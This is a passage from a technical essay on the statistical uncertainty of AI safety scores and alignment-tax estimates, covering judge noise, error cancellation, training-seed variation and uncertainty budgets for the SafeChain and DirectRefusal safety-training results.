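The estimated reliability coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Gringras estimates that lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, compared with 4.5 points for differences due to the choice of tests. Using twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the projected coefficient only to 0.51. But the calculation uses only five models, and the interval covers almost every possible value. Leaving out the sycophancy test raised the estimate to 0.58, and restoring data that Gringras had excluded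 lowered it to zero. These data therefore can't establish whether a combined safety score is reliable, which is a good reason not to base a model's release on one.

Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding Opus from the results reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main result still holds.

### What reruns, panels and human labels gain

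Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts more consistent without requiring extra runs. In Ayyagari's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), this lowered the share of inconsistent verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Averaging several runs removes more of the noise, and Ayyagari recommends at least five, but averaging doesn't correct a judge's consistent preferences. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one should beat the other, for instance because it belongs to a higher product tier. The main judge confirmed 12 of these expected results in every run, but only 8 held for every judge that assessed them, so adding a second judge is more useful than running the first a tenth time.

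Panels of judges reduce this error, but in Messing's projection, roughly halving the standard error took nine times as many calls. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) gets part of the benefit without extra calls by rotating the judges so that each labels an equal share of the responses. Suppose one judge scores 6 points above the panel's average, another 6 points below it and a third exactly at it. Using either of the first two for the whole test would shift the score by 6 points, but if each judge labels a third of the responses, these differences cancel out.

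With $n$ questions and $B$ judged responses to each, picking a judge at random for every response gives a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{generation}}+\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{nB}$$

apart from the variation between questions. Rotation removes the middle term. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, this lowered the variance by 27–40%, or the standard error by about 15–23%. Zhu and colleagues also simulated how often a cheaper test would name a different best model from the full panel of five judges. With the same number of calls, one judge did so 51% of the time, randomly chosen judges 33%, and rotation 20%. Having all five judges label every response, which leaves room for fewer responses, gave 27%.

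On MindEval, a test of mental health support, using a single judge changed which model ranked first 20% of the time, and all three ways of using several judges reduced this to zero. Neither benchmark consists of harmful requests, so the gain for safety scores is still a prediction. Rotation cancels only each judge's average strictness, so error remains when a judge is unusually strict or lenient on particular items. It also can't reveal a bias that the whole panel shares.

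Human labels can. If a judge correctly flags a share $t$ of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, a true harmful rate $\alpha$ produces a measured rate of

$$m=t\alpha+f(1-\alpha),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha=\frac{m-f}{t-f}$$

An evaluator can estimate $t$ and $f$ from a human-labeled sample, then solve for $\alpha$. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), correcting for false alarms lowered the estimated success rates of several attack methods. In one comparison, the method that had looked most effective became the least effective.

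To check their judge, Zhou and colleagues had one person label 185 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Agreement on unsafe responses, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.86 overall and above 0.8 in every language tested. Errors in judging translated text are therefore unlikely to explain the differences between forms.

The labeled sample has to include every model in the comparison, because a judge's errors can differ between them, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out. Suppose two models both give harmful responses 10% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of these. If it wrongly flags 2% of one model's harmless responses and 12% of the other's, the measured rates are 10.8% and 19.8%. Such a gap could easily arise if safety training teaches one model to explain its refusals and the judge mistakes the explanations for help.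 Correcting the error takes a fair amount of labeling. With 150 harmless responses from each model and a false-alarm rate near 5%, each estimate of that rate still has a standard error of 1.8 points.

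## Whether errors cancel when one score is subtracted from another

A confusing prompt or an overly strict judge distorts a score. If the distortion shifts the scores before and after safety training by the same amount, it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other to calculate the alignment tax. How far readers can trust published taxes depends largely on how often errors cancel in this way.

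### What cancels and what stays

Each score can be written as a sum of three parts:

$$S_{\text{before}} = A_{\text{before}} + e + d_{\text{before}}, \qquad S_{\text{after}} = A_{\text{after}} + e + d_{\text{after}}$$

Here $A$ is the model's average score over all the protocols an evaluator might reasonably have used. The chosen protocol shifts both scores by $e$, and it shifts each one by a further amount $d$ that depends on the version of the model. Subtracting gives

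$$S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}} = (A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}) + (d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{after}})$$

The shared error $e$ has vanished, however large it was. The interaction, $d$, remains. Metrologists express the same result through the correlation $r$ between the errors in the two scores:

$$u^2(\text{difference}) = u^2(\text{before}) + u^2(\text{after}) - 2r\,u(\text{before})\,u(\text{after})$$

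The formula for paired questions also applies to prompts, judges and settings. If the errors shared by both versions have variance $\sigma_e^2$ and the interactions have variance $\sigma_d^2$ for each version, then the correlation between the two versions' errors is $r = \sigma_e^2/(\sigma_e^2+\sigma_d^2)$. The variance of the difference is $2\sigma_d^2$.

The table applies the formula to three errors, each the same size before and after training and given in percentage points. Two come from the experiments described earlier with Messing's four MMLU prompts and Zhang's 12 judge instructions.

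| Uncertainty in each score | Difference, r = 0 | Difference, r = 0.5 | Difference, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (prompt, MMLU) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2.0 (invented) | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 8.8 (judge's instructions, DeepSeek V3) | 12.4 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

With $r = 0.5$, the tax is exactly as uncertain as a single score. Even with $r = 0.9$, a safety gain would still have an uncertainty of almost 4 points from the judge's instructions.

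Highly correlated errors also don't fully cancel if training makes the model more sensitive to test conditions such as the choice of prompt. Suppose that choice shifts the score by 1 point before training and 3 points after. Even if the errors are perfectly correlated, the difference is still uncertain by 2 points. If the errors tend to have opposite signs, $r$ is negative and the difference is more uncertain than either score.

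An evaluator can avoid guessing $r$ by running both versions under several prompts or judges and calculating the tax each time. The standard deviation of those taxes estimates the uncertainty from choosing one prompt or judge.

### When training changes how a model reacts to the test

Safety training is meant to change how a model responds to certain inputs, but it can easily also change how the model responds to the test format. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models with and without the fixed formatting text that normally surrounds a request. The table shows how far training on safe answers raised the share of harmful requests that a model handled safely, as judged by Llama Guard. WildChat is a collection of real user conversations.

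| Model | Harmful requests | Gain with template | Gain without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | StrongREJECT | 63.9 points | 43.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | StrongREJECT | 49.3 points | 33.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | StrongREJECT | 6.4 points | 16.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B | WildChat | 34.6 points | 18.7 points |

Changing the template changed the 7B model's StrongREJECT score by less than a point before training and by 21 points afterward, so the first score had almost no error to cancel the error in the second. The gain is large with either template, and nobody would doubt that the training worked, but a paper that reported either gain with only a sampling error would overstate its precision.

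An average can hide an interaction between the template and training, as it does for Qwen3-4B. Over three sets of harmful requests, the template's average effect changed little, from 13.8 points before training to 15.8 after, but its effect fell by 10.5 points on StrongREJECT and rose by 15.9 on WildChat.

The interaction can also depend on when training stops. Liu and colleagues followed a model through reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers. The model's dependence on the template grew during the first 40 steps and then shrank, while refusals of harmless requests kept rising. By the end, the 7B model refused an average of 74% of the prompts in three harmless sets, up from 2% before training. Many of these prompts contain words such as "exploit" that also appear in harmful requests. A computer security question in a capability test could trigger the same refusal, so its wording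 may have no effect before training and a large effect afterward.

Length limits are another likely cause. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) trained models to reason in Greek, and one model family then needed only a third as many tokens. A similar change during safety training would alter how many answers a token limit cuts off. Reasoning length also affects safety scores. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) forced the DeepSeek 7B model to answer without reasoning, which raised the share of StrongREJECT requests it handled safely from 36.4% to 99.7% without any training. Under that setting, safety training would have had almost nothing left to improve.

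Few-shot examples could have similar effects, since they helped one of the models that Pushkin and colleagues tested and hurt another. A model should resemble its own safety-trained version more closely than those unrelated models resembled each other, but the evaluator has to check. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast with agent software, where a prompt telling models to help users verify answers raised one leading model to the maximum score for doing so and had no measurable effect on another.

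Changing the prompt format sometimes changes the size of a difference between two scores without reversing its direction. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) compares how well base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models agree with a reference ordering of answers. The instruction-tuned version agreed better at every model size, in both plain and chat formats, but the chat format gave two of the tuned models much larger margins.

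An analogous problem arises when researchers subtract a base model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) from those of its aligned version to see what alignment changes. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, points out that the aligned model usually receives text in its chat template, while the base model receives plain text, so the difference mixes the effects of alignment and formatting. In three model families, this mismatch made the change look 2.0 to 3.9 times more complex, measured by the number of independent directions needed to capture 95% of it.

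Giving both models the same template removed that inflation, but the main direction of the change still bore little resemblance to the direction known to control refusals. Their similarity was 0.18–0.39, where 1 is a perfect match. When Nakamura also subtracted the average change on harmless prompts, the similarity rose to 0.50–0.86.

The study measures activations, not benchmark scores, so its factors of two to four do not indicate the size of a tax. An evaluator can still use the same design by testing both versions in both formats and comparing the two differences, as in the table above for safety gains.

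### The first reported taxes

Early papers disagreed about whether a tax existed, but they studied different interventions, so their results are not estimates of one quantity. Askell and colleagues reported that their alignment prompt reduced larger models' capability little or not at all. Ouyang and colleagues found that a full course of instruction training lowered scores on public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and they reduced these losses by mixing some of the original pretraining into the alignment stage. Yong Lin and colleagues, in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), found that averaging a model's weights from before and after alignment training gave a better compromise than the other remedies they tried.

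### Recalculating the safety tax on a reasoning model

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did much to popularize the term "safety tax" in *Safety Tax*. They trained s1.1-32B, a model that had already been trained to reason at length, for five passes on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. They did this with two datasets, SafeChain and DirectRefusal. In SafeChain, from the paper by Jiang and colleagues, the model reasons at length before it declines. In DirectRefusal, every answer starts with the thought "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.

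The capability scores come from the LM Evaluation Harness. The paper reports no error bars, so the ± values are unpaired standard errors calculated from the scores and the numbers of questions.

| Test | Questions | Before | After SafeChain | Loss | After DirectRefusal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 10.0 ± 12.2 | 13.3% | 26.7 ± 10.9 |
| GPQA | 198 | 58.6% | 51.5% | 7.1 ± 5.0 | 35.4% | 23.2 ± 4.9 |
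| MATH500 | 500 | 91.6% | 87.4% | 4.2 ± 1.9 | 48.8% | 42.8 ± 2.6 |
| Average | | 63.4% | 56.3% | 7.1 ± 4.5 | 32.5% | 30.9 ± 4.1 |

The largest SafeChain loss, 10 points on AIME24, is the least informative because it represents only three questions. The average loss is 7.1 points, with a 95% interval from a gain of 1.6 points to a loss of 15.8. Only the MATH500 loss, at 2.2 standard errors, is statistically significant at the usual threshold, and it is no longer significant after a correction for testing three benchmarks. Paired standard errors might well make the MATH500 loss clear, but the published scores are not enough to calculate them.

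On GPQA, SafeChain lowered the scores of two more reasoning models, LIMO32B by 8.1 points and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by only 1.0 point, or two questions. The average loss across the three models is 5.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.9 if the errors are unrelated. A real tax is therefore more likely than not, but these data give a poor estimate of its size.

Sampling error, however, does not plausibly explain the losses from DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal's average loss is more than seven standard errors from zero, and it lowered the other two models' GPQA scores by about 15 points each.

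It is less certain whether the loss reflects reduced ability or a habit of answering too soon, because the scores can't separate the two. The trained model scored 16 points lower on MATH500 than the ordinary chat model from which s1.1-32B had been built. Huang and colleagues had taught the trained model to think for six words and stop, and it may have carried that habit into mathematics. Forcing it to reason at length on the same problems would help to distinguish lost ability from habit.

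On 1,000 harmful prompts, SafeChain cut s1.1-32B's rate of harmful responses from 60.4% to 30.8%, and DirectRefusal cut it to 0.8%. For LIMO32B, however, the rate was 29.5% before SafeChain and 30.5% after, so the model would have lost 8 points on GPQA with no measurable gain in safety.

### The disagreement over SafeChain

Huang and colleagues present their losses as contradicting the original SafeChain paper, in which Jiang and colleagues concluded that the dataset preserves reasoning and sometimes improves it. The original results, for two smaller DeepSeek models, were:

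| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 79.5% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 83.6% | 86.6% | 83.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 43.3% |
| HumanEval | 39.0% | 63.4% | 45.1% | 54.9% |
| MBPP | 38.9% | 49.7% | 28.3% | 29.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.3% | 39.6% | 40.4% | 40.5% |

The two papers share only the AIME and MATH tests, and their results on those contradict each other less than they seem to. The 8B model lost 3.4 points on MATH-500, close to the 4.2 that s1.1-32B lost. On AIME, the 7B model lost two questions and the 8B model gained eight of 30, or 27 points. That gain seems odd, given that the 8B model didn't improve on GSM8K and got worse on MATH-500. Jiang and colleagues always took the most likely token, although the developer's default for these models was a temperature of 0.6, and a single such run on 30 questions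 is weak evidence of an improvement.

HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 24-point gain is far too large to be sampling error, but it probably isn't a gain in programming ability either. Jiang and colleagues also trained the 7B model on a comparison dataset that paired the same requests with safe GPT-3.5 answers containing no long reasoning. This cut its LiveCodeBench score from 39.3% to 14.5%, yet raised its HumanEval score to 62.2%, almost as much as SafeChain did. Liu and colleagues measured 89.6% on HumanEval for the same 7B model with no safety training. Most likely, the first protocol scored the original model far too low, and either kind of training made its answers easier to score. The error was smaller in the "after" score than in the "before" score, so it didn't cancel in the subtraction and produced a negative tax.

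The training differed too. Jiang and colleagues used 40,000 examples, more than half of them harmless requests, for two passes. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 examples, all harmful, for five passes, with a learning rate (which controls how far each step changes the model) five times as high. The SafeChain answers also came from a larger DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on a familiar style reduces performance less, which would fit their own DeepSeek model's small loss on GPQA. With so many differences, both papers could be right about the models they trained, but neither measures the tax of SafeChain in general.

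Despite all these differences, they agree that training on safety data without long reasoning made reasoning models much safer but much worse at hard problems.

### A checkpoint and a training method

The alignment tax reported for a training method is usually based on one model trained with that method. A random seed determines the order of the training examples and often some of the model's starting values, so training with a different seed produces a different model, called a checkpoint, with a different score.

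Training error cannot cancel, because the model from before safety training is a single fixed checkpoint and shares none of the randomness of the safety training run. In the formula, $u(\text{before}) = 0$ for this error, so all of it remains in the tax.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one Greek training run three times, changing only the seed. On 1,000 questions, the three models averaged 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, and the range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or method they had been trying to interpret. They estimated the sampling error of a test that size at ±3.4 points.

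The low-scoring run failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs. Its score on logic problems fell by about 20 points, mostly because it answered "unknown" where the others answered "true". Changing the seed therefore affected how the model used the answer format and options more than its ability to solve the problems.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that comparing two training methods would take about 11 runs of each to detect a difference of 6.3 points reliably, and about 40 for 3.2 points. A before-and-after comparison needs fewer, because only one side varies:

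$$n \ge \left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the tax. With $\sigma = 4.4$, a tax of 7.1 points needs about five runs and a tax of 2 points about 50. These numbers are only rough, since $\sigma$ comes from three runs and language training may vary more or less than safety training.

Other experiments suggest that the variation depends heavily on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports results for five fine-tuning seeds on standard language tests. The variances correspond to standard deviations of 4.3 points on the least stable task and 0.3 on the most stable. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which uses three seeds, MMLU scores varied slightly less than scores for cognitive biases.

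Safety scores also vary with the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a small Llama model whose harmfulness score after ordinary fine-tuning was 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. This was the most extreme case. Every run in the experiment made the model more harmful than the original, so one run was enough to find the direction of the effect, but not to compare two methods that differ by five points.

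### Low-cost methods and their error bars

Several papers since 2025 report that safety training can leave reasoning scores almost unchanged. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained reasoning models on the same DirectRefusal data that had earlier lowered reasoning scores so much. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Safety improved about as much as when all the weights were trained, and scores on mathematics, science and programming tests stayed close to those of the original models. Some scores fell slightly, and those of the 7B model rose.

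The evidence for this is better than a single pair of scores, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman averaged the scores of eight answers to each question and plotted the results after every pass through the training data. But successive passes of one run are not independent runs, and AIME still has only 30 questions. When comparing versions of LoRA, they also kept only the checkpoints with the best combinations of safety and reasoning, which favors checkpoints whose scores happened to come out too high.

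Studies disagree on whether the method works beyond reasoning models. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that LoRA refusal training had little effect on the general performance of two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, while full training could severely damage it. Sun and colleagues used the same two models and found that LoRA lowered scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by 16.1 and 12.9 points, while full training lowered them by only 10.2 and 7.0. The two papers used different training data and tests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman predicted from theory that LoRA would protect instruction following less well than reasoning, and their own experiment confirmed this.

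Showing that one remedy beats another takes more precision than showing that a tax exists. Sun and colleagues' method reduced the Llama model's IFEval loss from 10.2 to 7.0 points. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the unpaired standard error of that 3.1-point improvement is 3.0 points, not counting variation between training runs. The improvement's consistency across models and training methods is better evidence than its size in any single comparison.

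With the method from Liu and colleagues, their 14B model's average capability score was 1.7 points higher than the original's, an apparent negative tax. All of that increase came from MMLU, which rose by 6.8 points. The other three tests moved by 0.6 points or less.

Repeating the training is hardest when alignment starts in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered the average over seven capability tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Each full run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor, which was too much compute for the researchers to repeat it with other seeds. They did try adding the documents at three stages. Adding them throughout pretraining lowered the score on ARC-Easy from 85% to 74%, while adding them only near the end gave 83%. The paper mentions the changed order of the data as a possible cause of such differences,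 and repeating the runs with other seeds would reveal that kind of effect.

When training takes little compute, researchers can at least vary its settings. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained each combination of model and task with four LoRA settings and reported the mean and standard deviation of accuracy and harmfulness. The standard deviation reflects choices that another laboratory might make, but not the effect of changing the random seed.

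*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to Miller's recommendation by reporting 95% intervals for both capability and safety scores. It also states what the intervals leave out, including noise in the judge's labels and variation between training seeds. Each capability interval applies to a single score, so a reader comparing two models still has to treat the errors in their scores as unrelated.

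These recent experiments all use open models, most with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Developers of leading commercial models rarely release the version from before safety training, so outsiders cannot test both versions under several protocols to see which errors cancel.

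## A worked budget for one alignment tax, and how to compare papers

Outsiders can build an uncertainty budget for an alignment tax when the model and training data are public, as they are for the SafeChain experiment by Huang and colleagues. SafeChain training lowered s1.1-32B's GPQA score from 58.59% (116 of 198 questions correct) to 51.52% (102 correct). Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for either score, so several lines of the budget rest on assumed values, which readers with better information can replace.

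### Defining the loss

The measurand could be the average drop in accuracy, on questions like those in GPQA, after full fine-tuning of s1.1-32B for five epochs on 1,000 harmful SafeChain requests paired with safe answers. The average is over training seeds, repeated answers to the same question, reasonable prompts, and harness settings that accept every correct answer.

Huang and colleagues followed *s1* (2025) in choosing their capability tests, and *s1* always uses "GPQA" to mean the 198-question Diamond subset, so they presumably mean the same. They report using the LM Evaluation Harness but don't give its version, the prompt, the temperature or the token limit. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists the settings of four programs that run GPQA Diamond. Each has its own prompt, and the default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Someone repeating the SafeChain test would have to guess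 these settings, so the budget has to allow for different guesses.

### The five lines

If the two versions had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the loss would be 5.0 points. They answered the same questions, so the standard error depends on how many marks changed. At least 14 did, which would give 1.8 points. Suppose that a quarter changed, for example because the model got 32 questions wrong that it used to get right and 18 right that it used to get wrong. The paired standard error is then

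$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25-0.07^2}{198}}\approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points.

Some of those marks would have changed if Huang and colleagues had run the same model again, so the 3.5 points already include run-to-run variation. The budget separates that variation from the effect of the choice of questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured run-to-run variation on mathematics tests but not on GPQA. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%, and scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same. Treating that range as the limits of a Type B estimate gives $3/\sqrt{3}$, or 1.7 points, for each score. The run-to-run errors in the two scores are unrelated, so they combine in quadrature to contribute 2.4 points to the uncertainty of the loss. The choice of questions contributes the remaining 2.5 points, also in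 quadrature.

For prompt wording, the budget uses a standard deviation of 2.0 points in each score, the largest that Hua and colleagues found across templates when a judge marked the answers. The errors before and after training are assumed to have a correlation of 0.5. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the prompt effect they share, so only the prompt-by-model interaction adds error to the loss.

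Evidence on how much harnesses affect scores is mixed. Epoch AI measured 55% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs of a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model for which Anthropic had reported 65%, and attributed the gap to different settings. In a wider comparison, however, it found that most developers' GPQA scores agreed closely with its own. Huang and colleagues measured 58.6% on GPQA for s1.1-32B, close to the 59.6% that the developers reported for its predecessor, s1-32B. But on AIME 2024 they measured only 40.0%, compared with the 56.7% reported for s1-32B. The budget assumes limits of 3 points in either direction for each GPQA score, again with a correlation of 0.5.

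The training seed affects only the score after training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds. However, their model activates only part of its network for each token, and they leave open whether this increases the variation. The budget uses an assumed standard deviation of 3.0 points.

All values are in percentage points:

| Source | In each score | Correlation | In the loss | Type and basis |
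|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item sampling | 3.1 | 0.66, from the assumed changes | 2.5 | A, assuming that a quarter of marks changed |
| Repeated runs | 1.7 (assumed) | 0 | 2.4 | B, Epoch AI's range for another model |
| Prompt-by-model interaction | 2.0 (assumed) | 0.5 (assumed) | 2.0 | B, Hua and colleagues' largest value |
| Harness and answer extraction | 1.7 (assumed) | 0.5 (assumed) | 1.7 | B, limits of ±3 points |
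| Training seed | 0 before, 3.0 after (assumed) | None | 3.0 | B, other training experiments |
| Combined standard uncertainty | | | 5.3 | Root of the sum of squares |
| Expanded uncertainty, $k=2$ | | | 10.7 | |

The result is a loss of 7.1 ± 10.7 points, so the interval runs from a gain of 3.6 to a loss of 17.7. If the claim is only about the one checkpoint that Huang and colleagues trained, the budget excludes the seed line and the interval narrows to between a gain of 1.7 and a loss of 15.9.

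The assumed correlations affect the combined uncertainty only modestly. If the prompt and harness errors before training were uncorrelated with those after it, the combined uncertainty would rise from 5.3 to 5.9 points. With a correlation of 0.9, it would fall to 4.8 points.

### Data that would narrow the interval

A cautious reader might reject the assumption that only a quarter of the marks changed. With only the two published scores, the sampling term goes back to 5.0 points. Each row of the next table adds information to the row above it.

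| Information available | Combined standard uncertainty | Expanded uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The two published scores | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| Results for each question, if a quarter changed | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Five training runs instead of one | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| Eight answers to each question from every model | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| The same eight answers spread over four prompts | 3.6 | 7.1 |

Having the results for each question would shrink the interval most and should require no extra computing. More training runs would help almost as much. In this experiment, one SafeChain run took about 15 minutes on eight H200 processors, so four more would take about an hour.

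With all of this information, the interval would still reach almost to zero. GPQA Diamond is too small to measure a seven-point tax well, even in a careful experiment, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and only a larger test can reduce that part.

### The price of a point of safety

The same training cut the share of harmful responses on 1,000 prompts from 60.4% to 30.8%, a fall of 29.6 points. (The paper's text gives 29.1, which does not match its table.) The sampling error of that fall is about 2.1 points before accounting for pairing, which would probably reduce it.

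The judge is likely to matter more. The BeaverTails moderation model labeled every response, and it would understate the improvement if it mistook SafeChain's long reasoning for help. Assume that the choice of judge and instructions adds 6 points to the uncertainty of the fall and that the training seed adds 3. The combined standard uncertainty is then 7.0 points, and the judge accounts for 73% of the variance. With expanded uncertainty, the fall is 29.6 ± 14 points, so the training clearly reduced harmful responses.

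Dividing the capability loss $T$ by the reduction in harm $H$ gives a price:

$$C=\frac{T}{H}=\frac{7.07}{29.6}\approx 0.24$$

SafeChain cost about a quarter of a GPQA point for each point of harm reduction. If the errors in $T$ and $H$ are unrelated, their relative uncertainties add in quadrature:

$$\frac{u(C)}{C}=\sqrt{\left(\frac{u(T)}{T}\right)^2+\left(\frac{u(H)}{H}\right)^2}=\sqrt{\left(\frac{5.3}{7.07}\right)^2+\left(\frac{7.0}{29.6}\right)^2}\approx 0.79$$

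The price is therefore 0.24 ± 0.38 with $k=2$. About 91% of its variance comes from the capability loss, so a better judge would make the safety result much more precise but would hardly change the uncertainty of the price.

The formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when the reduction in harm is close to zero. LIMO32B's harmful rate rose slightly after SafeChain training, giving a ratio of −8, which can't be read as a tax per unit of harm reduction. In such cases, a paper should report the two changes separately.

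A ratio is also a poor way to compare methods that reach different levels of safety. DirectRefusal lost 23.2 points on GPQA for a 59.6-point reduction in harm, or 0.39 per point. SafeChain looks better on this measure, but it left 30.8% of responses harmful, compared with 0.8% for DirectRefusal. Later reductions in harm may lower accuracy more per point than earlier ones. If DirectRefusal's GPQA loss grew in proportion to its reduction in harm, it would have lost 11.5 points by the time it matched SafeChain's safety. The real figure could be 2 points or 20, depending on when during training the loss occurred.

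A fair comparison needs several versions of each model. Researchers could save checkpoints throughout training, measure the capability and safety of each, and compare the methods' capability losses at the same harmful rate. They would also have to account for uncertainty in the safety score. If each one-point drop in the harmful rate comes with a loss of 0.39 GPQA points, a 7-point error in the harmful rate becomes a 2.7-point error in the capability loss. Using one judge for both methods should cancel part of this error. The test prompts should come from a source that neither method trained on. Huang and colleagues' test prompts come from BeaverTails, the same collection as DirectRefusal's training requests.

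Refusal rates on harmless requests also need to match, because a single safety score can't show that two models are equally safe and equally usable. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-1.7B trained with each method. DirectRefusal had a much lower harmfulness score on StrongREJECT (5.8 against 57.5) but a much higher score on XSTest, which tests for unnecessary refusals (61.6 against 1.6). Lower is better on both.

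### Repeatability and reproducibility

Once a result has a budget, metrologists can ask whether another laboratory's result agrees with it. The international standard ISO 5725 separates variation within a laboratory from variation between laboratories. As Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki (2026), in *Bootstrap-Based Estimation and Inference for Measurement Precision Under ISO 5725*, explain, its basic model for result $j$ from laboratory $i$ is

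$$Y_{ij}=\mu+L_i+E_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $L_i$ is the laboratory's own shift and $E_{ij}$ is the error of a single run. The repeatability variance $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of $E$. The between-laboratory variance $\sigma_L^2$ is the variance of $L$, and the reproducibility variance is their sum:

$$\sigma_R^2=\sigma_L^2+\sigma_r^2$$

To estimate them, several laboratories each run the same test $n$ times. The variance among one laboratory's runs, averaged over the laboratories, estimates $\sigma_r^2$. The variance among the laboratories' averages, minus $\sigma_r^2/n$, estimates $\sigma_L^2$.

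More runs cannot make up for having few laboratories. If the two variances are equal and each laboratory does five runs, Takeshita and colleagues' formula gives the estimated between-laboratory variance a standard error of 85% with three laboratories and 51% with ten.

In a small trial of this kind in late 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). All three used eight solved examples with written reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. They measured scores of 96.4%, 94.8% and 89.9%.

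The teams then shared their code and logs and traced the differences to answer extraction and token limits. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The standard deviation between the three laboratories fell from 3.4 points to 0.9. Most of the original disagreement therefore came from faults that the teams could fix, and they might not have found them without comparing results.

### Judging two conflicting results

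To decide whether two results conflict, laboratories use the normalised error:

$$E_n=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt{U_1^2+U_2^2}}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the results and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are their expanded uncertainties. By convention, values between −1 and 1 count as agreement. A larger value means that the results measure different things or that at least one uncertainty is too small.

The institutes' trial included a clear failure. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the American team scored 82.7 ± 0.3 and the British team 73.3 ± 0.4. If these are standard uncertainties, the expanded ones are 0.6 and 0.8, and the normalised error is

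$$E_n=\frac{82.7-73.3}{\sqrt{0.6^2+0.8^2}}=9.4$$

The American team asked the model to reason and spent time improving its instructions, while the British team gave basic instructions. The teams varied the prompts on purpose, but the stated uncertainties didn't include that variation. Those uncertainties were therefore far too small for a claim about the model's general reading ability.

Published alignment taxes usually have the opposite problem. *SAFEPATH* (2025), which proposes another safety method, also tested SafeChain and DirectRefusal on GPQA. SafeChain lowered the score of the paper's 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from 44.4% to 43.4%, a loss of 1.0 point, compared with Huang and colleagues' 7.1. Calculated from the published scores alone, under the same assumptions as before, each loss has an expanded uncertainty of about 12.8 points. The normalised error is 0.3, so the two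 results do not conflict.

That is weak support for either paper, because the losses would have to differ by about 18 points for the test to detect a conflict. A laboratory can always pass by claiming a very large uncertainty, so readers should look at the uncertainties as well as at $E_n$.

The two DirectRefusal results do conflict, with $E_n=1.1$. Huang and colleagues measured a loss of 23.2 points for s1.1-32B, while *SAFEPATH* reports a loss of 3.0 points for its 8-billion-parameter model. Both papers could be right, since the models differ, but their results shouldn't be averaged into one "DirectRefusal tax".

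The training method is also part of the measurand. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, the SafeChain model scored 16 points higher on GPQA than the DirectRefusal model. In *ThinkSafe*, which used LoRA instead of training all the weights, DirectRefusal scored higher than SafeChain for Qwen3-1.7B, at 41.3% versus 38.1%. The number of training passes can differ even within one paper. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used five for full training and ten for LoRA.

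### A shared pair of models

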